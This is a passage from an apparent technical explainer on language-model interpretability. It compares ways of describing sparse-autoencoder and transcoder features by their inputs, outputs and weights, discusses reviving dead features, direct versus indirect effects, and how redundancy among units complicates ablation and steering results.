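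The analysis leaves out much of each projective field. It measures effects on one number, usually the score of the chosen category, whereas the 1988 weight diagram shows effects on all 24 output units. The modes also include only positive contributions. The sign unit in Lehky and Sejnowski's network works by inhibiting the convex rows, so this analysis would omit it. For language models, Melander and colleagues measured only computing time. On a 5.44-billion-parameter model, a 128-token text took about 0.7 seconds with a fast variant of the simple formula and 8 seconds with integrated gradients.

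### Describing a feature by what it promotes

Gur-Arieh and colleagues did study language models, and tested two ways of describing a feature from its outputs. One is projection onto the vocabulary. If $v$ is the list of weights with which the feature writes into the model, the effect on each token's logit is

$$w = W_U\,\mathrm{LayerNorm}(v),$$

where $W_U$ has one row of weights for each token and LayerNorm rescales the list to a standard size. Ignoring the rescaling, suppose that $v$ is (2, −1) and that the rows for "war", "price" and "tea" are (1.5, −1), (0.5, 0) and (−1, 1). The effects are 4, 1 and −3, so the feature promotes "war" and suppresses "tea". The researchers gave the 50 highest and 50 lowest tokens to a language model, GPT-4o mini, which wrote the description.

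The other method, TokenChange, measures the feature's effect by steering the model. They ran 32 short random texts through the model, fixed the feature at a high value, and calculated the average change in every token's logit. GPT-4o mini then wrote a description of the feature from the 20 tokens with the highest average changes and the 20 with the lowest. Both methods take far less computation than searching a large body of text for passages that activate the feature.

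They also needed separate tests for the two halves of a description. In the input test, another language model read the description and wrote five sentences that should activate the feature and five that should not. The description passed if the first five activated it more on average. In the output test, they steered the feature and two randomly chosen features while the model continued open-ended phrases such as "I think". A judge, again GPT-4o mini, then had to pick which of the three sets of texts matched the description, so guessing would be right a third of the time.

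The researchers ran these tests on more than 12,000 features from four small models with public weights. Descriptions based on activating passages generally did better on the input test, and those based on outputs did better on the output test, often by as much as 15 to 30 points. Descriptions that used all three kinds of evidence did best on both. For Gemma-2, a small Google model, combining the evidence raised scores by 6 to 10 points over the best single method. The exception was an input method that needs more computation because it writes several descriptions from activating passages and keeps the one that best predicts the unit's activity. It narrowly won the input test on the one model where the researchers tried it.

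Combining the evidence may have helped because the two sources often gave different descriptions of the same feature. Gur-Arieh and colleagues compared the description from activating passages with the one from the vocabulary projection for 100 features where both descriptions had passed both tests. The two were similar for 41 features. For 23, each supplied a different part of the meaning, as in the "war" example. For another 23, the description from the vocabulary projection was a more general version of the other, and for the remaining 13 the two had no clear relation.

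The scores have some weaknesses. A description passes the input test however small the difference in activity is, and the researchers called the output test fairly noisy. Even with the best methods, the judge picked the right texts only about 66 per cent of the time for features in the *residual stream*, the running total to which every layer adds its output. For features in the feed-forward layers, which process each token separately, the figure was 45 to 50 per cent. The wording of a description also matters, because the judge may find a short one easier to match to a set of texts.

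Later in 2026, *From Input to Output* (Liu, Li and colleagues) used a language-model agent to collect evidence about each feature and revise its descriptions. The agent scored 38.9 points higher than TokenChange on the output measure, so TokenChange had missed much of what could be learned from the features' effects. Of the features with reliable descriptions at both ends, 70.7 per cent had input and output meanings that were not equivalent. Gur-Arieh and colleagues' comparable figure is 59 of 100, though the samples and criteria differ. By either count, a label based only on activating inputs is incomplete for most of these features.

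### Reviving "dead" features

A feature's outputs can also help researchers find the inputs that activate it. Researchers call a feature in a sparse autoencoder "dead" if no text in their collection activates it. In some of the autoencoders for Gemma-2, up to 29 per cent of the features were dead. The usual labelling procedure can't label these features because it relies on describing the passages that activate them.

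Gur-Arieh and colleagues sampled 1,850 dead features and used the tokens each one promoted or suppressed to guess what might activate it. For each feature they tried 150 sentences written by a language model and 1,450 random combinations of the tokens. Nearly a third of the features, 491 in the residual stream and 85 in the feed-forward layers, became active on at least one of these texts. These features had seemed dead because the collection did not contain any text that activated them.

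Most of the successful texts were very artificial. The text was a single token after the start-of-document marker in 423 cases, and a sentence written by the language model in only 70. Like the bars of light, a one-token text shows that the feature can respond but gives little evidence of when it does so in ordinary use.

### Descriptions from the weights alone

Lehky and Sejnowski read their units' roles from the weights, without steering anything. Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Insights*, tried to do the same for language models. They used *transcoders*, which replace a feed-forward layer with a larger set of features, each with its own incoming and outgoing weights. If $a$ is the activity of an earlier feature, $d$ its list of outgoing weights and $e$ a later feature's list of incoming weights, the direct effect of the earlier feature on the later one is

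$$a\,(d \cdot e).$$

The part in brackets is the same for every input, like the weight between a hidden unit and an output unit in the shape-from-shading network. If $d$ is (1, 2) and $e$ is (0.5, 1), the connection has a strength of 2.5, and an activity of 0.4 adds 1.0 to the later feature's input.

Almost any two features have some connection by this measure, and most such connections are noise. WeightLens therefore keeps only connections far stronger than the rest. It lists the tokens that should activate a feature, either directly or through earlier features, then runs each one through the model and discards those that do not. It can also list the tokens that the feature promotes, but it has no similar way to check them, so this step is optional.

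WeightLens produced a checked description for 58.8 per cent of features in GPT-2, 32.7 per cent in Gemma-2 and 25.4 per cent in a small Llama model. These descriptions were about as good as, or better than, those based on passages that activate the feature, and they required neither a large text collection nor a second language model. But the descriptions based on passages covered more of what activates a feature. Many features respond to a token only in certain contexts, which the weights between tokens and features do not show.

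For those features, Golimblevskaia and colleagues ran the model on text and traced which earlier tokens activated a feature and which later tokens it helped to produce. One feature in Gemma-2 was active on the word "on" and certain verbs, and it mainly helped to produce phrases such as "the basis of" and "based on". Someone who looked only at the activating words would probably have concluded that it detects "on".

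### Direct and indirect effects

In the shape-from-shading network, a positive outgoing weight always raises the output unit's activity, because the S-curve always rises. In a language model, a feature in an early layer acts on the output directly through the residual stream and also indirectly, by changing what later layers do. Suppose the feature adds $a\,v$ to the residual stream, and $u$ is the row of weights for some token. Ignoring the final rescaling, each unit of activity changes the token's logit by

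$$u \cdot v + u \cdot J v.$$

The first term is the direct effect, which you can read from the weights. In the second term, $J$ describes how all the later layers respond to a small change, and it depends on the input.

The indirect effect can reverse the direct one. Suppose a feature has a direct weight of +1 onto a token, and a later unit reads the feature with a weight of +2 and has a weight of −3 onto the same token. When the later unit is inactive, the feature raises the token's logit by 1. When it is active, the total effect is 1 + 2 × (−3) = −5. Projection onto the vocabulary gives +1 in both cases. TokenChange averages over contexts, so if the later unit is active in a quarter of them, it gives −0.5, which matches the effect in neither case.

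The number of indirect routes grows quickly with depth. The smallest Gemma-2 model has 26 layers. If a signal from the first layer can pass through or skip each of the other 25, it has $2^{25}$ routes to the output, or about 34 million. We cannot tell from the weights alone which routes matter for a given text.

The experimental results are consistent with this account. In tests by Gur-Arieh and colleagues, descriptions from vocabulary projection did worst in the early layers and improved with depth. Golimblevskaia and colleagues found that features in early layers rarely contribute directly to the output, and that when they do, they usually affect only the next token. They also cite work by Emmanuel Ameisen and colleagues, who averaged the connections between features over many texts and found that the results often differed greatly from the raw weights.

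Hoang (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, measured how much a feature's effect varies by removing the same active feature in many contexts and comparing the resulting changes in the logits. If a feature had one fixed projective field, the changes would all lie along one line, differing only in size. Few features behaved this way. Hoang distinguishes features tied to fixed information, such as a fact about a person, from features that carry out an operation that depends on the context. Most of the second group had diffuse effects, with no consistent direction. Steering such a feature will not have a predictable result, even if the feature has a clear label and influences the output.

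The retina's bipolar cells presented the same difficulty, although in a language model a researcher can measure the effect in every context of interest.

### The case for starting with the inputs

Some researchers still put activating passages first, for practical reasons. In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) work with diagrams of the features that led a model to a particular answer. Sorting these features into groups with a common meaning can take a person one to two hours per diagram, so they gave the job to a language model. They told it to treat activating passages as "the primary evidence" and to use output tokens, which "can be noisy", only when they show a clear pattern.

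The method worked well on simple two-step questions. To complete "The capital of the state containing Dallas is", a model has to get from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin. In 97 of 100 such questions, the method found a group of features for the middle step. Suppressing the group made the correct answer less likely and amplifying it made the answer more likely, so the labels had identified features that affected the output.

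This is a good argument against relying on promoted tokens alone, but it doesn't justify inferring function from inputs. Such a diagram contains only features that researchers have already found to influence the answer, so they have measured the outgoing effects before anyone writes a label. Patel and colleagues also distinguish features that represent something from features that make the model "say" it. The word "of" before a city's name may activate a feature whose role is to produce the name. Features of the second type are labeled by their effect, even when the evidence for that effect is the word that usually comes next. The method worked less well on arithmetic, where the labels were too coarse to capture the steps researchers already knew about.

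### When many units carry the same signal

A unit can have a clear outgoing effect without the network depending on it. Oskin (2026), in *Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer*, built a language model with 125 million parameters in which some units explicitly compute "A and B" or "A and not B". One pair in the first layer separated common function words and punctuation from content words such as names. Removing this pair's output changed the model's error by less than 0.001 nats, so the probability the model gave to the correct next token changed by less than about 0.1 per cent.

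Oskin then took the combination of activities that represents the difference between function and content words, called a *direction*, and removed it from the whole layer's output. This did 148 times as much damage as removing a random direction of the same size, and removing a direction that marks sentence boundaries did 228 times as much. Many units carry each signal, so when one is removed the others make up for it, as they partly did in the 1990 ablations of orientation units.

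Whole blocks of units showed a similar pattern. Removing the logical units from any one layer after the first did little damage, but removing them from every layer raised the error by 5.16 nats, compared with about 3.5 nats for the separate removals added together. Removing them from the first layer alone raised the error by 2.23 nats, making the correct next token about nine times less probable on average.

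These figures come from one small model with an unusual design. The ratios of 148 and 228 also depend on the comparison, because removing a random direction may do almost no damage. Redundancy complicates both single removals and other measures of a unit's effect. Suppose an output is the sum of two units' activities, capped at 1, and both units have an activity of 1. Removing either unit, or slightly changing its activity, leaves the output at 1.

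| Measure | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Both units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activity × gradient | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Drop in the output after removal | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The outgoing weights are the same throughout, but each method measures something different. Activity multiplied by the gradient is zero because a small change in either unit has no effect. Integrated gradients divides the credit between the two units, and removal shows that the network needs only one of them, whichever it is.

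Redundancy also affects tests of feature descriptions. Golimblevskaia and colleagues checked whether steering a feature changed the output as its description implied. Scores were low for every method, including those that describe a feature from the passages that activate it. The researchers attributed the low scores to redundancy and suggested testing groups of features or whole circuits instead. Melander and colleagues already remove channels in groups, but only in image networks.
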